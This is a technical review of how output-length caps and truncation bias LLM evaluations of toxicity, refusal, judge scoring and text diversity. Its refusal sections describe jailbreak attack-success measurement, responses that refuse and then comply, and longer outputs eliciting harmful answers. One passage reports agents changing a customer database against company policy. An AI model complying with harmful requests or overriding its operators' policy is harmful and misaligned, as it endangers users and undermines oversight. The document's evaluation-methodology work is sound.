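A model's preference for a particular first token is a poor predictor of whether its answer will be right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes tests that forced models to start with each of their 20 most probable first tokens. Gemma4-31B-it gave nearly all its probability to one of them but was about equally accurate with the others. The first token mattered more for a base model, whose accuracy fell from 70.0 percent with its most probable first token to 55.3 percent with the twentieth.

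### What a short window captures

A short window works for behaviour that appears early or not at all, as flattery does in model B. Other examples are whether a response opens with a greeting or an explanation, many refusals, and a habit of answering in English whatever the prompt. A short window also works when the format puts the complete answer first, as Ahnert's fixed form does. The first token of a reasoning trace gives some indication of how long the trace will be.

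Judging a response by its beginning works poorly for final answers that follow a calculation, for the accuracy of long factual texts, and for lapses that can happen anywhere, such as a wrong pronoun. In these cases, the opening may look fine even if the response goes wrong later.

An evaluator can find out which case applies by letting a sample of responses run to the end and noting where the behaviour first appears. If it never first appears after the window in 300 complete responses, the evaluator can be about 95 percent confident that reading every response in full would raise the rate by no more than 1 percentage point. A larger increase would probably have produced at least one such case in the sample. Each model needs its own sample, because complete responses from B would not reveal late behaviour in A. For averages and final answers, which later text can raise or lower, the evaluator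 has to score the same responses twice, once in the window and once in full.

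## How does the cut change measured toxicity and refusal?

Tests for toxic language usually use a program to score a short piece of text, and a single word may change the score. Many refusal tests search the response for a phrase such as "I cannot help". A cut can remove the toxic word or the refusal before scoring, or split a harmless word so that the remaining part looks like an insult.

### Twenty-five short continuations

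A widely used test of toxic output comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, split each in half and used the first half as a prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each at most 20 tokens long. Perspective API, a program for moderating online comments, then gives each continuation a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to make people leave a discussion.

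The test reports expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. It also reports toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48 percent. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88 percent.

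A limit of 20 tokens suits the original task, since the second halves of the human-written sentences averaged 12 tokens. It usually leaves the model enough room to finish the sentence, but not to show what it would write next. Even within these sentences, the average toxicity score rose from 0.29 in the first halves to 0.38 in the second halves. *GLaM* (2021), which presents a Google language model, also reports that toxicity in this dataset tends to come later in the sentence.

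Because both results depend on the worst of 25 continuations, small scoring errors can have a large effect. If each continuation independently has a probability *p* of scoring as toxic, the probability of at least one toxic score is

1 − (1 − p)^25

GPT-2's 48 percent corresponds to a *p* of about 2.6 percent, if all prompts are alike. If the cut created a false insult in another 1 percent of continuations, the toxicity probability would rise from 48 to about 60 percent, even though the model was no more toxic.

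### Cut words and missing context

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, raised two objections to the 20-token limit. The first is that 20 tokens may not give enough context to judge whether a text is toxic. A few words can change that judgment. Their instructions told human raters to mark the ending of a sentence as toxic if it says that poor people don't deserve to live "in nice houses", but not if it says that they don't deserve to live "in squalor". If the text were cut just before those words, the raters could not tell the two sentences apart.

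The second objection is that the limit can cut a word short, since a token may be only part of a word. "Assessment", for example, could be cut to "ass", which a toxicity classifier may treat as an insult.

To avoid both problems, Welbl and colleagues repeated their tests with continuations of up to 100 tokens and removed any incomplete sentence at the end. They tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters and several ways of making it less toxic. One method removed toxic documents from the training data. Another filtered the output by generating up to four continuations, stopping if a second classifier rated one as harmless and otherwise keeping the least toxic. The table shows the toxicity probability for some of these versions.

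| Version | Non-toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, up to 100 | Toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Toxic prompts, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 44% | 37% | 87% | 86% |
| Strictly filtered training data | 17% | 4% | 41% | 24% |
| Filtered output | 5% | 2% | 31% | 29% |
| Both filters | 1% | 0% | 8% | 5% |

Welbl and colleagues describe the two tests' results as similar overall. Both filters reduced toxicity at either length, and combining them worked best. But the size of the reduction differed considerably between the tests. On non-toxic prompts, filtering the training data reduced the toxicity probability by about three-fifths in the short test and nine-tenths in the longer one.

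The ranking of two filtering methods also reversed on toxic prompts. Filtering the output worked better than filtering the training data at 20 tokens (31 percent against 41 percent), but worse at up to 100 tokens (29 percent against 24 percent).

The longer continuations had lower toxicity probabilities, even though more text gives a model more chances to write something toxic. One possible reason is that removing incomplete sentences removed false insults, along with any real ones in those sentences. Another is that Perspective API gives a single score to the whole text, so harmless sentences after an insult can lower the score. A text that counts as toxic at 20 tokens may therefore not count as toxic at 100, even though it still contains the insult.

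Welbl and colleagues changed the length and removed incomplete sentences at the same time, so their results cannot show how much each change contributed. Scoring the first 20 tokens of the longer samples, with and without the unfinished sentence, would help separate the two effects. An evaluator who wants to know whether a response contains any toxic sentence could also score each sentence separately and keep the highest score, so that adding more complete sentences could never lower the result.

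Some evidence supports the objection about context. Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective API's scores with human ratings for continuations of different lengths. For toxic prompts, agreement was weak when the continuation was shorter than 50 words and better when it was longer. For non-toxic prompts, agreement was about the same at every length. However, even a 40-word continuation is much longer than 20 tokens, so this is only indirect evidence about the original test.

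### Do longer texts get higher toxicity scores?

*GLM-130B* (2022) measured the toxicity of a Chinese-English model by letting it write up to 128 tokens and scoring only the first complete sentence. This was partly because Perspective API's scores seemed to increase with sentence length, and partly to compare models with different tokenizers fairly. Scoring one complete sentence avoids half-words and gives each model the same unit of text, but it misses any toxic text after that sentence.

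In *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data* (2022), Lahnala, Welch and colleagues trained a model to write less toxic text. Its continuations averaged 13.5 tokens, compared with 17.3 for an earlier method, so they checked whether it was less toxic only because it wrote less. When they compared continuations of equal length, their model had lower average toxicity at every length except one token. Brevity therefore did not explain the improvement.

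In the same comparison, average toxicity fell as continuations got longer. Lahnala and colleagues suggest that the prompt, which often makes a toxic reply likely, has less influence as the text gets further from it. But no continuation could exceed 20 tokens, so the trend may not hold for longer text. The short and long continuations were also different texts, which may differ in toxicity for reasons unrelated to length, so the comparison doesn't show how a short continuation's score would change if the model kept writing.

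Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested much longer responses in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023). They expected longer responses to be more toxic. To test this, they asked the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT for about 100 words, asked for about 500 words, or didn't specify a length. They used 20 requests for insults, 10 ordinary requests that had produced the most toxic replies in an earlier test, and 10 chosen at random.

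| Requests | Length requested | Average length (words) | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | none | 20 | 0.478 |
| Insults | 100 words | 74 | 0.463 |
| Insults | 500 words | 528 | 0.382 |
| Most toxic replies | none | 18 | 0.594 |
| Most toxic replies | 100 words | 41 | 0.352 |
| Most toxic replies | 500 words | 246 | 0.444 |
| Random | none | 135 | 0.066 |
| Random | 100 words | 93 | 0.119 |
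| Random | 500 words | 472 | 0.050 |

Longer responses were less toxic in the insults group, but toxicity had no consistent relationship with length in the other two groups, which contained only 10 requests each.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether Perspective API gives texts lower scores just for being long. They repeated each short insult 25 times to make it about as long as a 500-word response, and the score rose slightly. Length alone doesn't seem to lower the score. But the check doesn't show whether adding harmless text would lower it, because the repeated texts contained only insults.

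These results are also weak evidence about the effect of a cap, because a request for 500 words changes the response from the start. To measure that effect, an evaluator would need to score the same response cut off at several lengths.

This kind of test still has no standard length. GLaM's developers allowed up to 100 tokens per continuation on RealToxicityPrompts. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses continuations of 1,000 tokens in one test, fifty times the original limit. Toxicity probabilities from these studies are not comparable with each other, even for the same model and prompts.

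### How a short cap hides refusals

In tests of refusal, evaluators give a model harmful requests, sometimes altered to get round its safety training, and measure how often it complies. The result is called the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it in a way that includes the cap. In this report's notation, with a cap of *b* tokens and *N* test prompts, it is

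ASR(b) = (1/N) × Σ c(response i, up to token b)

where *c* is 1 if the scorer counts the response as a success for the attacker, and 0 if not. Σ means adding the results for all *N* prompts.

Many earlier studies scored attacks by phrase matching, in which a program searches the response for a list of typical refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with this scorer, changing the number of generated tokens could change the attack success rate by up to 30 percent. They concluded that comparisons between earlier studies were effectively meaningless because those studies had not used a common token cap.

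Under phrase matching, raising the token cap can only lower the attack success rate or leave it unchanged. HarmBench uses greedy decoding, so a model's 500-token response to a prompt begins with the same words as its 50-token response. The longer response contains every refusal phrase in the shorter one and may contain more.

Suppose 55 of 100 responses contain a listed refusal phrase in the first 20 tokens, and 80 contain one in the first 512. If every response without a listed phrase counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate is 45 percent with a cap of 20 tokens and 20 percent with a cap of 512. The short cap makes the model look easier to attack than it is, because some responses are cut off before the refusal appears. In a study that promotes a new attack, it also makes the attack look more effective.

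Phrase matching can misclassify responses even when the token cap is high. A model may give harmful instructions in full and then add that it "cannot recommend" following them. If that phrase is on the list of refusal phrases, the program records a refusal, and the measured rate of harmful responses can fall below the true rate.

Mazeika and colleagues set the cap at 512 tokens so that the rate would stabilize, and replaced phrase matching with a classifier for most requests. They trained the classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B, to identify responses that carry out the harmful request or clearly try to. It agreed with human judgments on 93.2 percent of a set of responses, compared with 69.9 percent for phrase matching.

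A classifier that detects harmful content is less sensitive to the token limit than one that checks for the absence of a phrase. It doesn't need the whole response, because a clear but flawed attempt counts as a success. Harmful content still counts even if a warning follows it.

The classifier can still misjudge responses if the cap is too short. Under HarmBench's rules, vague or very short examples of the harmful behaviour do not count, so a response that stops after an introductory sentence would usually count as a failed attack, even if the next sentence would have been harmful. With a 20-token cap, the classifier would therefore tend to understate attack success, while phrase matching would tend to overstate it.

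A cap of 512 tokens may also be too short for a reasoning model, which can use all 512 before starting its answer. Phrase matching could count the unfinished trace as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. The classifier would probably count it as a failed attack unless the trace contained harmful content. Neither result would show how the model would have answered.

### Responses that change course

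Some responses refuse at first and then do what the user asked. To test whether scorers judge these responses correctly, Mazeika and colleagues had a model without safety training write such responses to harmful requests. They also tested the scorers on harmless paragraphs unrelated to the requests. The first two columns of numbers show how often each scorer was right, and the last shows its agreement with people on responses from the models under test.

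| Scorer | Refusal, then compliance | Harmless paragraph | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 45.2% | 28.2% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 50.8% | 99.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 with a scoring prompt | 89.0% | 100.0% | 88.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 95.7% | 98.0% | 93.2% |

Phrase matching should misclassify every response of the first kind, since each contains a refusal. It was probably right on 45.2 percent of them only because those refusals used wording not on its list. It was usually wrong on harmless paragraphs because most contained no refusal phrase, so it counted them as successful attacks.

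If the cap falls between a refusal and the compliance that follows it, even a better scorer receives only what looks like an ordinary refusal. As with replies in the wrong language, the rate of harmful responses measured on short outputs is therefore a minimum for full ones, provided that later text does not undo the harm.

A response can also agree at first and then refuse. In that case, it matters whether the model gave any harmful content before it refused. The next table shows the verdicts for three kinds of response, assuming that the refusal uses a listed phrase and the classifier makes no mistakes.

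| Response | Phrase matching on the opening | Phrase matching on the full text | Classifier on the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, then complies | refusal | refusal | successful attack |
| Complies, then adds a refusal | successful attack | refusal | successful attack |
| Agrees, then refuses before giving anything harmful | successful attack | refusal | refusal |

Phrase matching misclassifies the first kind whether the evaluator scores the opening or the full text. It misclassifies the second kind only when the evaluator scores the full text, and the third only when the evaluator scores the opening, so changing the cap replaces one error with another.

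The HarmBench examples show how well the scorers handle refusals followed by compliance, but not how often models write such responses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that refusal phrases and compliance occur together. They tested three open models on 50 harmful requests and scored the responses with phrase matching and with a judge model that looked for a specific and convincing answer. In one set of tests on the model Vicuna-7B, the judge counted attacks on all 50 requests as successful, while phrase matching counted 46. If both scorers received the same responses, as the study reports, the judge found compliance on four requests where every response contained a refusal phrase. The phrase could have come before or after the harmful content.

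Phrase matching reported success much more often than the judge did. Averaged over eight attack methods and the three models, the attack success rate was 68.3 percent with phrase matching and 26.8 percent with the judge. In one group of 50 responses from Vicuna, 31 only repeated the request in English. Such responses contain no refusal phrase and no harmful help, and a higher token limit would not change that.

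Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the cap, so this gap shows how much the scorer alone can affect the results. They did not check the judge against human labels for all the responses, and it may have made mistakes of its own. An informal review of part of the results agreed closely with the judge on the responses it had counted as successful.

### When the software sets the length in advance

Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training changes the probabilities of a response's first few tokens more than those of later tokens. This helps explain why refusals often appear in the opening, but the finding applies to models that write from left to right. A language diffusion model instead starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over several rounds, often in no fixed order. The software has to set the number of positions before the model starts.

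For a model of this kind, the length setting can change what the model writes anywhere in the response. A 128-token response is not a longer response cut short, so it may differ from the first 128 tokens of a 1,024-token response to the same prompt.

Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrustLDM*, measured how much this affects safety in four open diffusion models by giving them harmful requests and using GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were harmful. In their main tests, with 256 tokens and nothing added to the requests, no model gave harmful answers more than 3 percent of the time.

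Mo and colleagues found a higher rate of harmful answers when they increased the response length. With plain requests, about 1 percent of answers were harmful at 128 or 256 tokens, compared with about 14 percent at 1,024. An evaluator who tested only the shorter lengths would have missed most of the harmful answers. Mo and colleagues suggest that a longer response gives the model more opportunities to drift into unsafe content.

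In tests with misleading text placed around the blank response, the rate peaked at a length of 256 or 512 tokens and then fell at 1,024. Mo and colleagues found that many of the longest outputs were repetitive or meaningless, so the models had become less able to give a harmful answer. The lower rate at 1,024 tokens therefore doesn't show that the models' safety training was working better.

The effect also depended on the behaviour being tested. Changing the response length made little difference to how well the models protected private information, as long as the prompt contained no misleading text. It also had little effect on a test of gender bias, in which the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each prediction is a choice between two options, so a longer response adds explanation but no further predictions to score.

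## How do judges and text statistics treat cut-off text?

A score can change because the scorer received only a fragment of the response. For example, a toxicity classifier can mistake half a word for an insult, even if the model's full response would have been fine. The generation cap can cut off a response, but the software that stores responses may also keep only their first few hundred characters, and the program that sends them to a scorer may shorten them again.

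### Judge models and unfinished responses

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, fine-tuned two small models to coach dental hygiene students and had five judge models score the feedback from 0 to 1. They capped responses at 1,536 tokens, three times the median length of the training responses, but 35 responses still reached the cap. All of these came from two versions of Qwen3-8B, so the researchers compared them with those versions' 365 responses that ended on their own.

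| Judge | Instruction following, finished | Instruction following, truncated | Completeness, finished | Completeness, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

All five judges gave truncated responses lower scores for following instructions, but the drop ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. How much truncation lowers a model's score would therefore depend on which judge an evaluator uses.

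GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated responses slightly more complete than the finished ones (0.807 against 0.781), which DeShong and colleagues regard as a failure of the judge. The difference is small, about four quarter-point steps in total across 35 responses. The ratings may also be reasonable, because nearly all the truncated responses contained the feedback and then ran on with repeated, unrelated or invented text until they reached the cap. The completeness score measures whether a response covers the important clinical points, and the feedback may have covered them before the extra text began.

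The study therefore mainly shows how judges react to unwanted extra text and provides little evidence about how they react to a missing ending. A lower cap that cut off the output just after the feedback might even have raised the scores.

Truncation more often removes something the judge needs. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), token limits cut off 65 percent of responses to MMLU exam questions and 57 percent of those to MedQA medical exam questions. Many of these responses stopped before stating an answer. The judge typically scored truncated responses 0 or 1, below the 2 that counted as correct.

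A program that searched the MMLU responses for an answer letter failed on at most 12.4 percent of them. It must therefore have found a letter in most of the truncated responses, but the model might have reached a different answer if it had finished.

People also find unfinished responses hard to score. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) studied how readily models give in when a user objects to an answer. Four annotators labelled 48 of the responses as correct, incorrect or erroneous. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.63 on the 38 complete responses but only 0.14 on the 10 that had reached the token limit, where 1 is perfect agreement. The second figure is rough because it comes from only ten responses, but it suggests that human labels may be a poor standard for checking a judge on unfinished answers.

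### Text shortened in storage or before judging

In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) tested twelve models on questions about Indian financial regulations. The software stored only the first 200, 300 or 500 characters of each answer, depending on the script. The program that prepared the text for the judge model then limited the model's answer to 500 characters and the reference answer to 300.

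Pall removed the judge's limits and had it score the 449 affected items again. The judge changed 52 verdicts (11.6 percent), 19 to correct and 33 to incorrect, so the total number of correct answers fell by only 14.

A cut could cause a judge to err in either direction. The judge may mark an answer wrong because its final figure was cut off. If the reference says that a fee is "2 percent, or 3 percent for late applications" and the cut falls after "2 percent", the judge may accept an answer that omits the late fee.

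Judging the items again could not restore text that the software had never stored. Of 4,128 stored answers, 554 were exactly as long as the storage limit allowed. Pall therefore reran eleven of the models with a cap of 512 tokens and stored their answers in full. Accuracy under a string-matching rule rose by 10.6 points for one model. Among the other ten, it rose for some and fell for others, by at most 4.2 points. Five models had also moved to a different service or route, so the rerun cannot show how much of any change came from the limits.

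Long transcripts of agents' work often exceed what an evaluator wants to send to a judge. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a judge decided whether agents had handled airline and retail customers' requests correctly. The software dropped the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters and kept the beginning and end. Each tool result also had a limit of 600 characters.

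Of 120 transcripts that people had labelled, 57 exceeded the main limit. When the judge received all 120 in full, it changed eight verdicts, five from fail to pass and three from pass to fail. Its verdicts had differed on only about 2 percent of episodes when it read the same text twice, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the eight changes. But its agreement with people on whether the agent had handled the task correctly rose only from 58.4 to 60.4 percent.

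The judge's most serious error was passing episodes in which the agent had changed the customer database against company policy. It passed all 11 of these episodes when given the shortened transcripts and 10 when given the full ones, so missing text was not the main reason it overlooked the violations.

Shortened text did more harm elsewhere in the same study, in runs where another model checked each database change before the agent could make it. The checking model received only recent messages, each cut to 800 characters, and 59.4 percent of the tool results in the retail tests were longer than that. In the episodes that Im traced, the cuts had removed facts such as the status of an order or proof of the customer's identity, and the checking model rejected valid requests. A small cut can therefore do more damage than a large one if it removes a fact the decision depends on.

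### Pairs that a cut made identical

Some evaluations compare two texts, and cutting them off can remove the only part that differs. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, could identify which of two replies a person preferred. Both texts in a pair contained the same conversation and differed only in the final reply.

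In an earlier version of the work, the software kept only the first 384 tokens of each text, which removed both replies from long conversations. This cut made the two texts identical in 615 of 8,000 pairs. Another 34 pairs were already identical, bringing the total to 649 (8.1 percent). The probe gave both texts in each of these pairs the same score. All 649 counted as errors because the scoring rule required the preferred reply to score higher.

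The reported accuracy was 56.5 percent, or about 4,520 correct pairs. Leaving out the identical pairs, or giving them the half credit that guessing would earn on average, changes the result:

4,520 / 7,351 = 61.5%

(4,520 + 649/2) / 8,000 = 60.6%

Keeping the last 384 tokens instead of the first also gave an accuracy of 60.6 percent. So the scoring rule had lowered accuracy by about four points, a large error when guessing would score 50 percent. Kirin recommends counting identical inputs, giving ties half credit, and keeping the end of the text when the replies differ there.

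The same thing could happen when a judge model compares the openings of two responses. If both begin with the same sentence and the scoring window ends there, a judge model required to pick a winner has no basis for choosing.

### Why counts of distinct words depend on length

Many studies measure how varied a model's writing is. A simple measure is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has six words, five of them distinct, so its ratio is 0.83. "The dog sat on the rug" has the same ratio. Together they have twelve words but only seven distinct ones, so their combined ratio is 0.58, even though neither sentence has changed.

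The ratio falls because a longer text has more chances to reuse a word. Suppose a program picks each word at random from a list of 1,000, all equally likely. The expected number of distinct words after *n* picks is

V(n) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^n)

and the expected ratio is V(n) / n:

| Words in the text | Expected distinct words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 394 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 |
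| 2,000 | 865 | 0.43 |

The program chooses words the same way throughout, but its writing would look more than twice as varied with a cap of 100 words as with a cap of 2,000.

*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows that Distinct, a widely used measure of how varied text is, falls sharply as texts get longer. This happened both with words drawn from a fixed distribution and with real subtitles. The paper proposes a corrected version and warns that changing a decoding setting can make a model write less and so appear more varied.

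The effect is also large in ordinary prose. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares scores for news articles and their summaries. One score adds up the shares of single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs that are distinct, so its maximum is 4. Full articles, averaging 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences, averaging 76 words, scored 3.04. That gap is nearly as large as the range among summaries by six language models, from 2.67 to 3.12, though openings may differ from the rest of an article in other ways.

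Length can therefore distort comparisons between base models and assistants. Many studies have found that fine-tuning makes a model's output less diverse. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* argues that fine-tuned models often write longer responses, which lowers diversity scores even if the content is just as varied. A low token limit would shorten those responses and could hide part of the difference between the models.

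Some measures favour long texts instead. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) warns that longer stories can score high on DSI, a measure of how widely a story's words range in meaning, mainly because of their length. An evaluator therefore has to check whether each statistic rises or falls with length before deciding which models a cap favours.

### When cutting texts to equal length helps

The simplest way to keep length from distorting a statistic is to give every text the same length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* does this by cutting all the summaries to the length of the shortest. Before the cut, StableLM's summaries were the longest and looked the least varied, possibly only because of their length. After the cut, StableLM was still among the most repetitive models on two of the scores, so length did not fully explain the result.

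Cutting all answers to the same length can also remove accidental clues to their source. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) tests whether a classifier can identify which AI system wrote an answer. Many of one system's stored answers stopped mid-sentence, and in one part of the data a storage fault had cut half of them to about 100 characters or fewer. A classifier could have identified that system from where its text stopped. The study therefore repeated its tests using only the first 800 characters of every answer, which removed the original ending from all but 24 responses.

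Cutting every text to the length of the shortest has practical drawbacks. A single ten-word reply would reduce every response to ten words. If a new model writes something shorter, the evaluator has to recalculate all the earlier scores, which makes the method unsuitable for public rankings. *Diverse, not Short* avoids cutting by ranking each text only against others of the same length. A story in the top tenth for its length gets the same rank whether it has 100 words or 500.

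Cutting texts to equal length distorts judgements of completeness. Suppose one answer describes a burn and its treatment in 60 words, and another takes 150 words because it explains the injury first. If both are cut at 60 words, their type-token ratios are comparable, but the longer answer has lost the treatment, and a judge would mark it as incomplete because of the cut. The type-token ratio can be calculated from a sample of the writer's words, but judging completeness requires the whole response, because the relevant content could appear anywhere in it.

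Automatic metrics that compare a text with a reference can also fail to penalise cut-off text. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added deliberate errors to texts and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is in meaning to a reference, did not reliably fall when summaries stopped too early.

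*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) states that dividing a judge model's score by the number of words does not reliably adjust it for length. The researchers instead penalised changes in length during training so that the models they compared would write stories of similar length. Only people who train the models can do this. Other evaluators can store each response in full, calculate word statistics on equal-length samples, and give the judge the whole text.

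## When does one cap treat models, languages and conditions unequally?

A single token cap can affect models unequally, though evaluators often use one to make comparisons fair. A cap of 500 tokens hardly affects a model that writes 150 tokens per answer, but it cuts off most answers from a model that writes 900. The same problem arises with languages that need more tokens for the same content, and with experimental conditions that make a model write more. The cap biases a comparison whenever it changes one side's score more than the other's, even if few responses overall reach it.

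### Two equally able models with different scores

Suppose two models can each solve 80 of 100 problems without a token cap. All of Model A's responses fit within the cap. Model B writes longer explanations, and 10 of its responses reach the cap before the answer. If B would have solved 8 of those 10, it scores 72 percent and A scores 80 percent. The cap has created an 8-point gap, although it cut off only 5 percent of the two models' responses.

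Now suppose a lower cap cuts off 30 responses from each model, and each model would otherwise have solved 24 of those 30 problems. Both models score 56 percent, which is far too low, but the comparison between them is still correct.

Let *T* be a model's truncation rate and *g* the amount by which accuracy on its truncated responses would rise if they could finish. The cap then changes A's lead over B by

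T_B × g_B − T_A × g_A

In the first example this is 0.10 × 0.80 − 0, or 8 points. Equal truncation rates don't guarantee a fair comparison, because *g* can differ too. In Opoku and Banahene's test, a higher cap helped Phi-3-mini much more than SmolLM2, although their truncation rates were similar. If *g* is zero on both sides, unequal rates don't distort the comparison. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Llama-3.1-70B finished its truncated outputs when it had more tokens, and none of the verdicts changed.

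### Models that write more

*LatentMD* capped responses from all nine of its models at 7,168 tokens because that was the most that would fit in the context window of Gemma-2-9B, the smallest of the nine. The cap cut off about 12 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses but almost none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, partly because Gemini wrote two to three times as much for the same prompts.

Gemini's losses also depended on the programming language in the prompt. In the main experiment, it reached the cap in 26.1 percent of responses about Go and 22.2 percent of those about JavaScript, but only 2.2 percent of those about shell scripts. Because *LatentMD* leaves truncated responses out of its scores, Gemini's score covers a different mix of tasks from GPT-4o's. The paper excludes Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from the comparison because it lost too many responses.

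Even a very high cap can affect a close ranking. In the programming tests of *GVS5H*, a cap of 128,000 tokens cut off 150 of Qwen3.8-27B's 500 runs but none of GPT-5.6-Luna's. GPT-5.6-Luna led by 70.4 to 66.8 percent. Raising Qwen's cap to 250,000 tokens reduced that lead from 3.6 points to 0.4. Long reasoning traces also explain why some larger Qwen models scored below a smaller one under a tight cap.

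### Checking a result on three versions of the text

Uneven truncation can also reveal which model wrote a response. This is a problem for *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, which uses a classifier to identify AI systems from their answers. In one subset of that study, three systems answered questions about brands in five industries under a cap of 1,024 tokens. About 83.1 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 2.2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 0.5 percent for Perplexity's sonar-pro.

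The study therefore ran the main test, which pooled this subset with others and covered five systems, on three versions of the text.

| Text given to the classifier | Answers | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the most common system |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stored | 5,028 | 98.14% | 31.5% |
| First 800 characters | 5,028 | 97.84% | 31.5% |
| Complete answers only | 3,921 | 97.86% | 36.7% |

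Cutting every answer to 800 characters discards content. Keeping only complete answers avoids that loss but removes 1,107 answers, 1,065 of them from Gemini. The classifier's accuracy barely changed with either method, so truncation does not explain its success.

Other results from the same data are less certain. In the industry subset, Gemini named 3.01 brands per answer and GPT-5.2 named 3.91. Among complete answers the averages were 3.10 and 3.91, but only 211 of Gemini's 1,250 answers were complete. The rest might have named more brands if they had continued, so the cap could have caused Gemini's lower count.

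The share of answers that stop mid-sentence also understates the cap's effect on GPT-5.2. Another 136 of its 1,250 answers were empty, which the study attributes to the same cap. Most of the affected prompts called for long answers. Empty and unfinished answers together make up about 13 percent of GPT-5.2's total.

In the subset where a storage fault cut Gemini's answers short, their median length was 104 characters, compared with 1,894 for GPT-5.2's. A program that rates how positive a text sounds, from −1 to 1, gave GPT-5.2 an average score 0.511 higher than Gemini's. Cutting GPT-5.2's answers to the same lengths as Gemini's reduced the gap to 0.043, so nearly all of the apparent difference in tone came from the difference in length.

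### Languages that need more tokens

A token cap allows less text in a language whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared six tokenizers on translations of the same texts. English averaged 1.23 tokens per word, Danish 1.87, Swedish 1.91 and Greek 3.09. The Greek figure ranged from 2.29 with Llama 4 Maverick's tokenizer to 5.73 with Qwen3's.

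Tokens per word can mislead because one language may use a single word where another uses two. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) instead compares the total number of tokens in translations of the same sentences:

P = tokens in the other language / tokens in English

For Hindi, *P* is 4.78 with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.57 with GPT-4o's. A cap allows 1/*P* as much content as it would in English, so 1,000 Hindi tokens carry about as much as 209 English tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer, or 637 with GPT-4o's.

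*M-GATE* (2026) reports that Khmer takes about 13 times as many tokens as English with the Mistral and NVIDIA tokenizers, while no script tested takes more than 3.4 times as many with Google's. Even in English, Claude 4.7 and 4.8 average 3.1 characters per token, and other models average about 4.2 to 4.8. A 1,000-token cap would allow the two Claude models about 3,100 characters and the others about 4,200 to 4,800.

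Multiplying the cap by *P* would not fully correct for this, because models may also write longer reasoning in some languages. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) gave models the same questions in 43 languages. Claude's Thai prompts took 2.71 times as many tokens as the English ones, but its Thai output took only 2.01 times as many. GPT's prompts were longest relative to English in Greek, but its output was longest in Icelandic, at 1.51 times the English length.

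In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) show how this can distort an experiment. They asked five models 68 questions in both English and Norwegian and requested answers to each version in both languages, which gave four conditions. They set the cap at 1,000 tokens for three models and 2,000 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and left Gemini 2.5 Pro at its software's default.

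The software did not record stop reasons, so the researchers looked for answers without final punctuation and found 110.

| Prompt language | Answer language | Average words | Answers without final punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 428 | 14 |
| English | Norwegian | 204 | 18 |
| Norwegian | English | 268 | 20 |
| Norwegian | Norwegian | 345 | 58 |

Of the 110 unfinished answers, 69 percent were in Norwegian, and nearly all of the excess over English came from Norwegian answers to Norwegian prompts. Those answers had 20 percent fewer words than English answers to English prompts, but 31 percent more tokens (804 versus 614, counted with GPT-4's tokenizer). DeepSeek V3 had 13 unfinished answers in this condition and none in the other three.

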